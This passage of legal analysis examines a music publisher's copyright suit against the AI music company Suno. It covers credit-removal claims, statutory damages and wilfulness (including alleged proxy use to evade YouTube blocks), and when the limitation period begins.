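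Fair use also matters to the credit-removal claim. Bersh (2026) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that section 1202 has no fair use defence and that courts have applied its intent requirement very weakly, but the statute still requires a link to infringement. In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on a section 1202 claim because he had already found its training to be fair use, so there was no infringement for the missing credits to conceal. If other judges follow him, a fair use win would probably end Reservoir's credit-removal claim but leave its circumvention claim in place.

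The credit-removal claim relies almost entirely on the leaked code and the proxies, and even with that evidence it is probably the weakest of the three.

### Wilfulness and the size of an award

If Reservoir wins on copying and chooses statutory damages, the jury will pick an amount for each song from a very wide range:

| Basis | Per song | For 1,050 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $210,000 |
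| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $787,500 |
| Rate of the *Bartz* settlement, for comparison | about $3,000 | about $3.15 million |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $31.5 million |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $157.5 million |

A finding of wilfulness raises the maximum award per song but not the minimum, so a jury could decide that Suno infringed wilfully and still award $750 a song. Jurors could also punish bad conduct without that finding. If evidence about proxies persuaded them to award $20,000 a song instead of $5,000, the total would rise from $5.25 million to $21 million.

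In California, copyright infringement is wilful if the infringer knew about it, was reckless, or deliberately avoided finding out. Evidence that Suno evaded blocks would help show what its employees knew. If YouTube blocked Suno's address and an engineer responded by buying access to thousands of home connections, the engineer must have understood that YouTube did not want the downloads to continue.

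That still falls short of knowing that the downloads infringed Reservoir's copyrights. YouTube may block a scraper to save bandwidth, so even a company that sincerely and reasonably believed its copying was fair use could have expected to be blocked. Suno has defended its training as fair use since 2024, and before June 2025 there was no ruling on generative AI to contradict it.

The proxies are better evidence against Suno's claim of innocence. To reduce damages to $200 a work, Suno would have to prove that it had no reason to believe it was infringing. Testimony from employees who deliberately disguised where their requests came from would be weak support for that claim.

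Reservoir also has evidence of Suno's attitude that does not come from the hack. Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that lawsuits from labels were "the risk we had to underwrite". He added that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started with label deals, according to Music Business Worldwide's account of the Poseidon complaint. In its own complaint, Reservoir accuses Suno of planning to "infringe now" and settle cheaply later.

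Rodriguez's remarks are suggestive, but he was speaking as an investor, and expecting a lawsuit doesn't mean he expected Suno to lose. An internal message in which a Suno engineer discussed copyright and proxies together would be far stronger evidence, but nobody has reported one from the leaked material.

The leaked code could help Reservoir more on wilfulness than on any other issue, but as reported it does not prove that Suno acted wilfully. Without it, Reservoir would have to rely on the investor's remarks and whatever evidence Suno's own emails contain.

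### The three-year limit

The three-year limit on copyright claims generally applies to claims under sections 1201 and 1202 too. If the three years run from the date of the copying, anything Suno did before October 21, 2023 is too old to sue over.

Some of the collecting almost certainly happened more than three years before Reservoir sued, since Suno released its test version in July 2023. If Suno downloaded "Ring of Fire" on June 1, 2023, and the three-year limit ran from that day, Reservoir's time to sue would have expired almost five months before it filed.

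California's federal courts, however, usually count from discovery. In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for older infringements too, although it assumed without deciding that this discovery rule is correct. The important question is therefore when Reservoir should have known:

| Event that might have alerted Reservoir | Date | Three years later |
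|---|---|---|
| Suno releases its test version | July 2023 | July 2026 |
| The labels sue Suno | June 2024 | June 2027 |
| Suno answers that it trained on nearly all good-quality music online | August 1, 2024 | August 1, 2027 |
| The labels accuse Suno of stream ripping | September 19, 2025 | September 19, 2028 |
| 404 Media reports on the leaked code | July 15, 2026 | July 15, 2029 |

Reservoir sued too late only if the first date applies. A little-known test product is weak evidence that a publisher should have suspected the copying of its catalogue. The August 2024 answer is a much more natural starting date. The labels' trade group said at the time that Suno and Udio had "finally admitted" to massive unlicensed copying, according to Law360. Even counting from the labels' original lawsuit, Reservoir sued about eight months before the deadline.

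The July 2026 disclosure is therefore of limited help to Reservoir. It could support a later start to the limitations period for the claims about Bright Data and Deezer, which the earlier news did not reveal. It would matter more to a publisher that waits until 2028 to sue. If the Supreme Court rejects the discovery rule, the disclosure would not help at all, because the limitations period would start with each act of copying, regardless of what the owner knew.

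In that case Reservoir would need dates for individual copies. It could still sue over a download from 2024, or over a new copy Suno made when training a later model, even if the original download was too old. Which songs remained in the case would depend on Suno's logs and training records.

Reservoir included its circumvention claim from the start, so it won't have to ask the court to add one later. In October 2025, a judge refused to let Concord and the other publishers add BitTorrent claims to their first lawsuit against Anthropic, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).

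Neither Rijo nor Music Business Worldwide reports that Reservoir argues about the time limit. Gerencia's lawyers may have had the time limit in mind when they said Bright Data's role became public with 404 Media's report. Reservoir does not have to address it in its complaint, because Suno would have to raise it as a defence.
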